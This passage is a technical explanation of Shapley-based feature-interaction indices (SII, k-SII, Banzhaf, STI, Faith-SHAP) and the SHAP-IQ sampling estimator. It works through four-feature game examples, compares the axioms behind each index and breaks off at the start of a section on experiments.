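The oldest proposal, the Shapley interaction index (SII), did not aim for efficiency. According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, the game theorist Guillermo Owen defined the index for pairs, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens gave it axioms in 1999 in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They wanted to explain why a player has a large Shapley value, which could come from the player's own strength or from cooperation with others.

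SII is a weighted average of discrete derivatives over all coalitions T that contain no member of S:

SII(S) = sum over T of [|T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] · Δ(S; T).

The weights come from ordering the features at random, with the members of S merged into one player. Each order gives a discrete derivative, taken at the set of features that come before the merged player, and SII is the average over all orders. If S is a single feature, SII is the Shapley value.

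In the four-feature game, the discrete derivative of the pair {1, 2} is 1 when features 3 and 4 are both present and 0 otherwise. Treated as a single player, the pair comes after both 3 and 4 in a third of all orders, so its SII is 1/3. Each single feature's SII is its Shapley value, 1/4. The values for the four features and six pairs add up to 4 · 1/4 + 6 · 1/3 = 3, although the output rises by only 1.

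In Grabisch and Roubens's derivation, linearity and the dummy axiom make every group's score a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. The recursive axiom then fixes the weights. For a pair, it sets the interaction of i and j equal to the score of i in a game where j is always present, minus the score of i in a game where j is always absent. The scores of larger groups follow from those of smaller ones in the same way. In the example, making feature 2 permanent leaves an AND game over three features, in which feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3. Removing feature 2 leaves a game whose output is always 0, so the difference is 1/3, as before.

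Once the single-feature scores are Shapley values, the recursive axiom determines every other score. The resulting scores don't satisfy efficiency in general, because the Shapley values already add up to v(all features) − v(no features) and the scores of the larger groups don't always add up to zero.

Starting the recursion from the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights all coalitions T equally, at 1/2^(d − |S|) each. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices as one formula with different weights. In the four-feature game, the Banzhaf index gives 1/4 per pair and 1/8 per feature, for a total of 2. In place of efficiency, it satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two features are merged, the new feature's score is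 the sum of their separate scores. Merging features 1 and 2 leaves a three-feature AND game, where the merged feature's Banzhaf value is 1/4, the sum of the two original values of 1/8. Its Shapley value is 1/3, which is less than 1/2, the sum of the two original values of 1/4.

### k-SII and the source of negative scores

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restored efficiency by correcting SII. Their n-Shapley values, also known as k-SII, keep the SII scores of the largest groups and adjust the smaller ones. For maximum order 2, the adjusted score of feature i is

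SHAP value of i − 1/2 · sum over all other features j of SII({i, j}).

Each pair score enters the total once as itself, and each of the pair's two members gives up half of it. The total therefore stays equal to the sum of the SHAP values. For any order k, the general formula is

k-SII(S) = sum over K of B(|K|) · SII(S ∪ K),

where K runs over all sets of features outside S, including the empty set, for which S ∪ K has at most k members. The factors B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are the Bernoulli numbers 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. They are exactly the numbers that make the corrections balance. A triple's SII, for example, enters its own score with factor 1, the scores of its three pairs with factor −1/2 each and those of its three features with factor 1/6 each. These factors add up to 1 − 3/2 + 1/2 = 0.

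In the four-feature game with maximum order 2, each pair's score stays 1/3. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so its score is 1/4 − 1/2 · (3 · 1/3) = −1/4. The total is 6 · 1/3 − 4 · 1/4 = 1, as efficiency requires.

The negative scores are easy to misread, because no feature in this game ever lowers the output. They arise because all six pair scores include part of the same four-way effect. Together the pairs have a score of 2, twice the output, and the features have to offset the excess. If the explanation allows larger groups, the negative scores first move to the pairs and then disappear:

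| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the last row of such a table always contains the Möbius coefficients. They also showed that scores change from one order to the next only if the value function contains interactions above the lower order. A user who finds a puzzling negative score at order 2 can therefore compute order 3 and check whether the score changes.

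### STI and the interaction distribution axiom

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) requires efficiency from the start and replaces the recursive axiom with the interaction distribution axiom. This axiom covers AND games, where the value is nonzero only when every member of a group R is present. Every smaller group inside R must then score zero unless it has the maximum size k. In the four-feature game this sets a = 0, so 4a + 6b = 1 gives b = 1/6.

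The resulting Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STI) has two parts:

- For groups smaller than k, STI(S) is the Möbius coefficient m(S).
- For groups of size k, STI(S) = (k/d) · sum over T of Δ(S; T) / C(d − 1, |T|), with T again running over the coalitions that contain no member of S.

The second part also averages over random orders, but without gluing. The quantity averaged is the discrete derivative of S at the set of features that come before all members of S. In the four-feature game, this derivative is 1 for the pair that comes last and 0 for every other pair. Each of the six pairs is equally likely to be last, so each scores 1/6, and the total is 1. The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. STI gives each smaller group its derivative at the empty coalition and divides the remainder among the groups of size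 k.

The four indices give different pair scores because they weight coalitions differently. The first three columns of numbers below show, for a pair among four features, how much weight each index gives to coalitions T of each size. In the AND game, the pair's derivative is non-zero only when both other features are present, so the pair's score equals the weight in the third of these columns.

| Index | T empty | T has one feature | T has two features | Score per pair | Score per feature | Total |
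|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| k-SII | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| STI | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |

### The dispute over the axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to SII mainly because it inflates interactions. In an AND game over n features, the pair scores add up to n/2, which is 5 for ten features, while the output rises by 1. The inflation grows with the size of the interacting group, so dividing by a constant cannot remove it.

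They also considered the correction that k-SII later generalized. Their example is the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3, where one would expect each feature to have a main effect of 1. STI gives 1 per feature and c/3 per pair. SII gives c/2 per pair, and the corrected feature score is 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its definition). With c = 9, each feature would score −0.5, although it adds 1 to the output on its own and more when the other two are present.

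Their third example, a majority vote, is weaker evidence against SII than they suggest. The output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. SII is zero for every pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider unreasonable, while STI is 1/3. But the discrete derivative of a pair is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, so zero is the correct average if both cases count equally. STI gets 1/3 by giving the first case twice the weight of the second. They also call the triple's SII of −2 non-intuitive, but it is exactly the change in the pair's interaction when the third feature is added.

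SII is easier to defend as a description of cooperation, which is how Grabisch and Roubens presented it, than as a division of the output. On that reading, its scores are overlapping averages, and nobody should add them up. Even some supporters of the index have criticized the recursive axiom. Fujimoto and colleagues called it technical and "tailor-made", and derived SII without it. Their argument uses partnerships, groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. A partnership behaves like a single player, so its interaction should equal that player's value. In the four-feature game, features 1 and 2 form a partnership. Treated as one player, they are one of three players that the game needs, so their interaction is again 1/3.

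Tsai and colleagues find both added axioms less natural than the original four. They argue that the recursive axiom makes the answer unique but may sacrifice other properties, including efficiency. They also object that STI favors groups of the maximum size. A smaller group's score depends only on what its members do when all other features are absent, and the scores of the largest groups cannot capture everything this leaves out.

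Their example is a team of eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 on average through friction, so a team of s ≥ 2 people produces s − 0.2 · s(s − 1)/2. A team of five or six produces 3, but one person alone and the full team of eleven both produce 0. STI gives zero to every person and every pair, as it would in any symmetric game where the empty team, one person and the full team all produce 0, regardless of what teams of other sizes produce. SII gives each pair −0.1, and the Banzhaf index gives −0.213, close to the actual loss of 0.2. Tsai and colleagues did not test k-SII, but its formula gives 0.5 per person and −0.1 per pair, which at least reflects both the individual contributions and the friction between people.

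Dhamdhere and colleagues had already conceded that the scores of the largest groups mix interactions of many sizes. They said that raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. In return for this mixing, every score below the maximum order is simple to interpret, because it reflects an interaction of exactly its group's size.

The argument for k-SII is based on its link to additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that if a model is a sum of functions of at most k features each, k-SII, STI and Faith-SHAP all return the same scores under marginal removal, and that these scores recover such a sum. Faith-SHAP, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, chooses the scores that best reproduce the value function across all coalitions. The efficient indices therefore differ only in how they treat effects that involve more features than the chosen maximum order. Such effects are common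 in practice. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income and a nearest-neighbor classifier both relied on interactions of very high order. For models like these, pair scores mean little unless they are reported with the index and the maximum order.

### Reading the sign of a score

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of a pair's SII: a positive score indicates complementarity (on average, each feature raises the other's contribution), and a negative score indicates redundancy. Fujimoto and colleagues extend this interpretation to three features, where a positive score means that the third feature raises the interaction of the other two. They add that pairs within a group may still interact even if the group's score is zero.

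As the example of "bad" and "awful" showed, the labels "complementary" and "substitutes" fit only when the features push the output upwards. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied STI to a random forest that predicted Boston house prices. When the predicted price was below average, the single-feature scores were negative and the pair scores positive. They read these pairs as substitutes, probably because the features were correlated, although under the usual rule a positive score means that the features are complementary. To interpret a pair score, one therefore has to compare its sign with the signs of its members' scores.

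The sign of an interaction can also depend on the index. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, eleven family members decide whether to run wind turbines. The first turbine costs nothing because the family already owns it, and building several at once earns a discount. One member alone brings in 3 units and two bring in about 1.8, so the pair's interaction is strongly negative when nobody else joins, but it is positive at every larger coalition. STI gives each pair −0.29 and SII gives −0.12, while the Banzhaf index, which puts only 1/512 of its weight on the empty coalition, gives 0.09.

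A negative interaction has two possible causes, even when all indices agree on the sign. In August 2026, Oh argued that one cannot tell from an interaction score whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. The evidence includes the two games from the first section, an OR with both inputs on and an AND with one input off. In both, the interaction is −1/4 and the main effect of feature 1 is 1/4. But the main effect of feature 2 is 1/4 in the OR, where it substitutes for feature 1, and −1/4 in the AND, where it switches feature 1 off.

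Oh tested this on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. A rule that used only a feature's own k-SII score and its pair score was at least 99% accurate for features that the context amplified, reversed or left alone. For substitution and switching off, its accuracy was 0 by design, because it had no information to distinguish them. Adding the total score of all other features raised overall accuracy from about 50% to between 88% and 91%, slightly better than the 86% to 88% of Oh's own method. With TreeSHAP interaction values, which are exact for tree ensembles, the same addition reached only 80% to 81% and missed most reversals. A k-SII explanation therefore often contains enough information to distinguish substitution from switching off, but the reader has to look at more than the pair's score.

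## Faith-SHAP: interactions as coefficients of the best polynomial fit

Tsai and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) wanted an efficient index that needs neither the recursive axiom nor the interaction distribution axiom. They started from the regression behind KernelSHAP, in which Shapley values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to the value function. Faith-SHAP adds a coefficient for every group of up to k features and uses the coefficients of the best fit as scores.

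### From a linear fit to a polynomial

An explanation with a score E(L) for every group L of at most k features makes a prediction for each coalition S:

g(S) = sum of E(L) over all L ⊆ S with |L| ≤ k.

The sum includes the empty group, whose score is the constant. With on/off features, the score of a pair multiplies the product z1z2, so g is a polynomial of degree k. Faith-SHAP chooses the scores that minimize

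sum over S of π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))²,

where S runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. The weight π(S) is the one that KernelSHAP uses, and the fit must again be exact on the empty and full coalitions. With k = 1, the scores are SHAP values.

The four-feature AND game is small enough to solve by hand for k = 2. Let each feature score a and each pair b. An exact fit on the full coalition requires 4a + 6b = 1, the equation that the four axioms alone could not solve. The regression supplies the missing condition. It predicts a for coalitions of one feature, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three, while the game's value is 0 in all these cases. There are 4, 6 and 4 such coalitions, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 each, so the error to minimize is

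a² + (3/4)(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)².

Substituting b = (1 − 4a)/6 and setting the derivative to zero gives a = −1/5 and b = 3/10. The scores add up to 6 · 3/10 − 4 · 1/5 = 1.

The table compares this fit with the predictions of the other efficient indices. The true values are 0 for coalitions of one, two or three features and 1 for all four.

| Index | Per feature | Per pair | One present | Two present | Three present | All four | Weighted error |
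|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 1/4 | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.813 |
| STI | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.271 |
| k-SII | −1/4 | 1/3 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Faith-SHAP | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.138 |

Faith-SHAP has the smallest error by construction, but k-SII comes close. As in k-SII, the negative feature scores only offset the pair scores.

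### Which weights give which axioms

Tsai and colleagues first considered the same regression with arbitrary positive weights, and worked out what each axiom demands of them:

- **Linearity** holds for any weights, because the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in the values it fits.
- **Symmetry** holds if and only if a coalition's weight depends only on its size.
- **Dummy** holds if the weights treat features as independent, so that a coalition's weight is the probability of drawing it when each feature is switched on separately with its own probability.
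- **Efficiency** holds if and only if the empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which makes the fit exact there.

The condition for the dummy axiom is sufficient but not necessary, and KernelSHAP's weights do not meet it. For weights that are finite everywhere, Tsai and colleagues proved that linearity, symmetry and dummy together leave only two free parameters: the share of the total weight on coalitions that contain a given feature, and the share on coalitions that contain a given pair.

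If the second share is at least the square of the first, a coalition's weight is the chance of getting it by drawing a probability p from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and then switching on each feature independently with probability p. KernelSHAP's weighting is the limit in which p is almost always very close to 0 or 1, so the empty and full coalitions outweigh all the others.

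Adding efficiency leaves only one weighting, π, up to a constant factor. Symmetry and efficiency require weights that depend only on a set's size and are infinite for the empty and full sets. When k = 1, the four axioms force the scores to be Shapley values, and among these weights only π and its multiples produce them. Because the index uses the same weights for every maximum order k, π is also the only candidate for higher orders.

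The harder part of the proof is showing that π still satisfies the dummy axiom when k is larger than 1. Tsai and colleagues show that a fit with a dummy feature reduces to the same fit without it. Suppose there are four features and feature 4 is a dummy. The coalitions {1} and {1, 4} then have the same value and a combined weight of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 2, 4} also have a combined weight of 3/8. This matches the weighting for three features, which gives coalitions of one and two features equal weight. A second identity between the weights ensures that every group containing the dummy scores zero.

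This result replaces the two older axioms with a fifth condition, that scores be the best fit under some weighting. Tsai and colleagues present the result as a way to avoid additional axioms, but *TT-FSI* (2026), which develops a faster way to compute the index, calls this condition the faithfulness axiom. k-SII and STI also satisfy the other four axioms, so the case for Faith-SHAP depends on whether a user wants scores that predict the model's output for many coalitions. If so, the condition is easier to justify than a rule about AND games.

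### The formula in Möbius coefficients

Solving a regression over 2^d coalitions looks unavoidable, but the Shapley weights allow a closed formula. For a non-empty group S of s ≤ k features, the score is

E(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · [s / (k + s)] · C(k, s) · sum over T of [C(t − 1, k) / C(t + k − 1, k + s)] · m(T),

where T runs over all groups that contain S and have more than k members, and t is the size of T. Each group of up to k features keeps its own Möbius coefficient. The coefficients of larger groups do not fit into the explanation, so the formula distributes them over the smaller groups inside them.

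In the four-feature AND game, the only non-zero coefficient is m = 1 for t = 4. With k = 2, the formula gives:

- per pair: 2/4 · C(2, 2) · C(3, 2)/C(5, 4) = 1/2 · 3/5 = 3/10
- per feature: −1/3 · C(2, 1) · C(3, 2)/C(5, 3) = −2/3 · 3/10 = −1/5

The factor (−1)^(k − s) makes the signs alternate. If a large group has a positive coefficient, the groups of size k inside it receive positive shares, those of size k − 1 negative shares, and so on. Raising the maximum order can therefore reverse the sign of a score:

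| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the order from 2 to 3 changes each pair's score from 3/10 to −1/5, although the model and the input are the same. The scores change because each one is a coefficient in the polynomial fitted at the chosen order, and adding terms to a regression can change the coefficients of existing terms. If v has no interactions above the chosen order, the second part of the formula is zero, and raising the order leaves the existing scores unchanged.

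The formula also shows that Faith-SHAP reduces the inflation that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized in SII but does not eliminate it. In an AND game over r > 2 features, order-2 Faith-SHAP gives each pair 6/(r(r + 1)) and each feature −2(r − 2)/(r(r + 1)). The pair scores add up to 3(r − 1)/(r + 1), which stays below 3 for any r, whereas the SII total grows without limit. For ten features, the Faith-SHAP total is about 2.5, half that of SII.

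### The largest groups as averages of discrete derivatives

For groups of exactly k features, Tsai and colleagues also express the score as a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

E(S) = [(2k − 1)! / ((k − 1)!)²] · sum over T of [(k + |T| − 1)! (d − |T| − 1)! / (d + k − 1)!] · Δ(S; T),

where T runs over all coalitions without any member of S. The weights are positive and add up to 1. For a pair among four features, coalitions of zero, one and two other features get total weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These weights lie between those of SII and the Banzhaf index.

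Here, all four indices average the discrete derivative of S over random coalitions in which each feature outside S is switched on independently with probability p. They differ in how they weight the values of p. SII weights all p from 0 to 1 equally, and the Banzhaf index fixes p at 1/2. STI uses a density proportional to (1 − p)^(k − 1), which is highest at small p, so the empty coalition gets a large weight. Faith-SHAP uses a density proportional to p^(k − 1) · (1 − p)^(k − 1), which peaks at 1/2 and becomes narrower as k grows. At k = 1 this density is flat, and the average is the Shapley value.

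Scores below the maximum order can't be interpreted this way. They are still weighted sums of discrete derivatives, but some weights can be negative. For a single feature among four with k = 2, the Möbius formula implies total weights of 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 on coalitions of zero, one, two and three other features. The score therefore mainly reflects what the feature adds to small coalitions, and it falls if the feature adds more to the coalition of all three others. STI's score for a single feature is much easier to explain to a user. Tsai and colleagues describe their result for the largest groups as a modest first step and leave the general question open.

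### Faith-Banzhaf

Giving every coalition the same finite weight gives a related index, Faith-Banzhaf. Its fit need not be exact for any coalition, so it does not satisfy efficiency. It does satisfy a version of 2-efficiency at the maximum order, which means that if two features are merged into one, a group containing the merged feature scores the sum of the two groups that have one of the original features in its place. Tsai and colleagues proved that, for at least three features, no other index in this best-fit family satisfies that property together with linearity, symmetry and dummy. They credit the underlying approximation to Hammer and Holzman, who published it in 1992, and to Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, who derived the general formula in 2000.

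In Möbius coefficients, the Faith-Banzhaf score is

m(S) + (−1)^(k − s) · sum over T of (1/2)^(t − s) · C(t − s − 1, k − s) · m(T),

with T as before. For groups of size k it equals the Banzhaf interaction index. In the four-feature AND game it gives 1/4 per pair, −1/4 per feature and a constant of 3/16. Its prediction for all four features is 0.69 instead of 1, but it is closer than Faith-SHAP for coalitions of two and three features, and also for single features. Users therefore have to choose between matching the actual prediction exactly and fitting altered inputs more closely on average.

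The open-source library shapiq estimates both indices by regression, under the names FSII and FBII. Its default maximum order is 2.

### Two games with eleven players

Tsai and colleagues used the eleven-member team game to argue that Faith-SHAP gives more sensible answers. In a milder version, each pair loses 0.1 through friction instead of 0.2, so a team of five produces 4 and the full team produces 5.5. The last column below shows the sum of each index's scores for a team of five.

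| Index, maximum order 2 | Per person | Per pair | Prediction for five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-SHAP | 0.95 | −0.091 | 3.9 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 4.0 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.51 | −0.113 | 1.4 |
| STI | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Only the two faithful indices come close to the contribution of 1 and the loss of 0.1 that define the game. SII gives pairs a score of zero, which implies no friction. k-SII would return the same two numbers as SII, because its correction depends on those pair scores. STI gives pairs a positive score, because one person alone produces nothing and the entire output of 5.5 must therefore be assigned to the 55 pairs.

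But the game suits Faith-SHAP unusually well. Except for teams of one, the output is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the team size, with coefficients of 1 per person and −0.1 per pair, so an index that fits the best quadratic polynomial should come very close to them. Teams of one shift the scores only slightly, to 21/22 per person and −1/11 per pair. They also cause Faith-SHAP's one large error, a prediction of 0.95 for someone working alone, who actually produces 0. STI predicts that case correctly.

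The second example, the family with the wind turbines, is less one-sided. STI and SII give negative pair scores, even though the members gain by sharing a discount. Faith-SHAP gives 1.20 per member and 0.07 per pair, and Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.19 and 0.09. Tsai and colleagues credit only the two Banzhaf indices with detecting the cooperation, but their table also shows a positive pair score for Faith-SHAP.

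Faith-Banzhaf does at least as well as Faith-SHAP at finding the intended pair effect in the second game, so the examples support fitting a polynomial to all coalitions more than they support the Shapley weights. It is also easy to construct a game that favors STI. For the model x1 + x2 + x3 + 9·x1x2x3, which Dhamdhere and colleagues used to criticize corrected SII scores, order-2 Faith-SHAP gives 4.5 per pair and −0.5 per feature. These are the same scores they objected to, whereas STI gives each feature the expected 1.

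Yet Faith-SHAP's predictions are better overall in this game too. With one feature present, it predicts −0.5 when the true value is 1, and with two, it predicts 3.5 when the true value is 2, so it misses by 1.5 each time. STI is exact for one feature but predicts 5 for two, missing by 3. The −0.5 score is misleading as a description of one feature, but it reduces the error when used in a formula for predicting coalitions.

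### Film reviews and the number of model calls

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-SHAP to BERT, a pretrained language model, which they used to predict the probability that a film review is positive. The model received only the first two sentences of each review and classified 82% of reviews correctly. The researchers estimated the effects of single words and pairs of words from 4,000 sampled coalitions per review, with a lasso penalty. For each coalition, they deleted all other words from the text.

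One review began "I have Never forgot this movie", and the model gave it a 99% probability of being positive. Faith-SHAP scored the pair "Never" and "forgot" at +0.818 and the two words on their own at −0.163 and −0.254, for a total contribution of about +0.40. STI and SII also ranked this pair first, with scores of 1.077 and 1.166. Tsai and colleagues claim that Faith-SHAP's advantage is in its scores for single words. STI scores a word by comparing a one-word review with an empty one, which means little for a model trained on sentences, and SII's pair scores cannot be added to its word scores.

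A second review, which called a film a "truly appalling waste of space", shows redundancy. "Appalling" scored −0.251 and "waste" −0.345, but their interaction scored +0.257, because either word alone makes the review negative.

These scores are estimates, and some look unstable. For "only good" in a negative review, the paper reports −0.375 in its main text and −0.243 in its appendix, with the same stated number of samples and the same penalty. Both values are clearly negative, but they differ by 0.13, which is larger than many of the scores the appendix lists among the 15 most important. The penalty also shrinks scores towards zero, so even a stable result would not be the exact Faith-SHAP value.

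In a separate test, Tsai and colleagues counted how many times each method has to call the model. They took 50 reviews of 15 words and computed the exact scores from all 32,768 coalitions. They then increased the number of samples until the average squared error of the pair scores fell below 0.001 (a typical error of about 0.03). They repeated the test with a boosted-tree model on bank marketing data with 17 features.

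| Data | Faith-SHAP | STI | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 15 words | 887 | 2,781 | 3,960 |
| Bank marketing, 17 features | 894 | 7,368 | 10,422 |

Faith-SHAP needed about a third as many calls as STI to estimate pair scores for the reviews, and about an eighth as many for the bank data. The test compared each index's estimates with that index's own exact values, so it doesn't show whether Faith-SHAP's scores described the model better.

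The test also used different estimation methods for different indices. It estimated Faith-SHAP by regression with a lasso penalty, but STI and SII by averaging over random orders of the features. This penalty helps when few interactions matter, as in the artificial functions that Tsai and colleagues also tested, one of which had 70 features and only 30 active groups. Regression can also be used for other indices, and shapiq includes a regression method for SII and k-SII. Part of the saving may therefore come from the estimation method rather than the index.

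### When the best fit is poor

The best polynomial of a given degree can still describe the model badly. For example, suppose a game has three features and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Order-2 Faith-SHAP gives each feature 1/3 and each pair 0, the same explanation it gives for the additive model (z1 + z2 + z3)/3. The fitted polynomial predicts 1/3 when one feature is on and 2/3 when two are on, while the true values are 1 and 0. A reader would conclude that no features interact, although every pair interacts strongly.

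Enouen and Liu extended their theorem about SHAP values to Faith-SHAP, showing that scores of order k are enough only if no model in the class has interactions among more than k features. Otherwise, the explanation mixes the larger interactions into the scores of smaller groups. With ten features, an order-2 explanation still leaves 968 independent directions in which the value function can change without changing the explanation, compared with 1,013 for SHAP values.

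Faith-SHAP scores predict an output for every coalition, so users can measure the fit by drawing new coalitions, calling the model on them and comparing its outputs with the predictions. In the odd-number game, this check would reveal errors of 2/3. Efficiency doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the scores add up to the correct total however poorly they predict the outputs for coalitions between the empty and the full one.

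Raising the maximum order improves the fit but quickly increases the computation needed. A review of 15 words has 121 scores at order 2 and 576 at order 3, counting the constant. With 100 features, there are 5,051 and 166,751. Without a penalty or some other assumption, the regression needs at least as many different coalitions as it has free coefficients. Exact scores for an arbitrary model require all 2^d coalitions.

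Faith-SHAP scores take much less computation if the structure of v is known. When v has no interactions above some modest size, the Möbius formula uses only the coefficients up to that size, so computation time grows polynomially rather than exponentially in d. Thies and colleagues apply the formula to decision trees and reduce each Faith-SHAP score to a sum over the leaves.

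## SHAP-IQ: estimating interaction indices by sampling coalitions

SHAP-IQ (Shapley Interaction Quantification) estimates scores for an existing interaction index that the user chooses, such as SII or STI, from a limited number of model calls. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) designed the method for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and dummy. Before that, each index needed its own estimation method.

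### Exact scores and permutation sampling

An exact score generally requires the value of every coalition. In SII, for example, every coalition has a non-zero weight in the score of every pair, so leaving one out can change the result. The number of coalitions grows from 16,384 with 14 features to about 1.07 billion with 30. At a thousand model calls per second, explaining a single prediction with 30 features would take more than 12 days.

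The usual way to estimate SII and STI was permutation sampling, which draws random orders of the features and computes discrete derivatives along them. For SII, an order updates the estimate for a pair only if the two features are adjacent. An order of 14 features contains 13 adjacent pairs, out of 91 possible pairs. Each derivative takes four values of v, so by Fumagalli and colleagues' count, 52 model calls update one seventh of the pairs. Reusing the values shared by neighboring derivatives would reduce this to 28 calls, but the other 78 pairs would still get no update.

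For STI, each ordering updates every group of the maximum size but takes many more calls, 364 for pairs and 2,912 for triples. A budget of 16,384 calls is enough to compute all the scores exactly, but it covers only five orderings when the maximum order is 3.

### One model call for every group

In SHAP-IQ, Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this waste by regrouping the terms in the definition of an index by coalition. An index of this kind is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, each of which adds and subtracts values of v.

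Take a group S of s features and any coalition T of t features, r of which belong to S. The other t − r features of T lie outside S. The value v(T) appears in exactly one discrete derivative of S, the one at this outside part, and its sign there is (−1)^(s − r). If w(j) is the index's weight for a derivative at a coalition of j features, the score becomes

I(S) = sum over all coalitions T of (−1)^(s − r) · w(t − r) · v(T).

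The factor in front of v(T) depends only on the size of T and its overlap with S, so a program can compute all the factors in advance. The value v(T) is the same for every group S, so one model call can update all the scores.

For SII with four features, the weight w for pairs is 1/3 at the empty coalition, 1/6 at a coalition of one feature and 1/3 at a coalition of two. A call for T = {1, 2} then contributes to the six pairs as follows:

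| Pair | Members in T | Features of T outside the pair | Factor for v({1, 2}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0 | +1/3 |
| {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} | 1 | 1 | −1/6 each |
| {3, 4} | 0 | 2 | +1/3 |

The factor for {3, 4} is positive although T contains neither feature. The discrete derivative of {3, 4} at {1, 2} compares four coalitions, and the one with neither feature added, {1, 2}, has a plus sign.

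The six factors add up to 1/3 + 1/3 − 4/6 = 0, so this call shifts credit between pairs without changing their total. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the factors for SII and STI also add up to zero at every coalition with at least k features present and at least k absent, where k is the group size. If SHAP-IQ evaluates all smaller and larger coalitions exactly, its estimates of k-SII and STI satisfy efficiency no matter how few of the others it samples. Faith-SHAP lacks this property. Its weights for pairs among four features are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the factors for T = {1, 2} add up to 0.3 + 0.3 − 4 · 0.2 = −0.2.

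For single features, the rearranged formula gives the Shapley value. Each coalition's value counts positively toward the scores of its members and negatively toward those of the other features. With four features, v({1, 2}) is multiplied by 1/12 in the scores of features 1 and 2, and by −1/12 in those of features 3 and 4. Fumagalli and colleagues showed that, for single features, SHAP-IQ gives the same estimates as Unbiased KernelSHAP, an earlier variant of KernelSHAP, but computes them with a weighted sum instead of a matrix calculation.

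### The estimator

SHAP-IQ evaluates some coalitions exactly and draws m others at random, where p(T) is the probability of drawing T. The estimate for a group S is

exact part + (1/m) · sum over the drawn coalitions of [v(T) − v(∅)] · factor / p(T).

Dividing by p(T) corrects for some coalitions being sampled more often than others. Subtracting v(∅) leaves the exact score unchanged, because a group's factors sum to zero over all coalitions. The factors rarely sum to zero in a random sample, so without the subtraction a large v(∅) would add noise to every score.

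The exact part covers very small and very large coalitions, which are few and have large weights. With 14 features, the coalition that contains only the pair itself has a weight of 1/13 in the pair's SII, while one with the pair and six other features has a weight of 1/12,012. By default, SHAP-IQ samples in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. It starts with the empty and full coalitions and works inwards, evaluating all coalitions of a given size if each would be drawn at least once on average. With 14 features and a budget of 1,000 calls, this rule covers all 212 coalitions that have at most two features present or at most two absent. The remaining 788 calls are random draws from the other 16,172 coalitions.

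The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions is the true score. Fumagalli and colleagues also give a bound on the error. If σ² is the variance of a single draw's contribution, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most

σ² / (m · ε²).

Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws. Users can also estimate σ² from the same draws and attach a margin of error to each score.

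But σ² can be large even for simple models. Suppose the model is z1 + z2 + z3 + z4, which has no interactions, and SHAP-IQ evaluates every coalition exactly except the six with two features. For the pair {1, 2}, the exact part gives 0, which is correct. The six remaining coalitions each have a value of 2 and are drawn with probability 1/6. Drawing {1, 2} or {3, 4} contributes 4, and drawing any of the others contributes −2. These contributions average to zero, but after 100 draws the typical error is still about 0.28. Permutation sampling would make no error here, because every discrete derivative of a pair is zero. SHAP-IQ's advantage is that it uses each model call to estimate every score, but only experiments can show whether this outweighs the extra noise.

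### Tests on text, images and synthetic games

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on three kinds of value function, with budgets of up to 2^14 = 16,384 calls:

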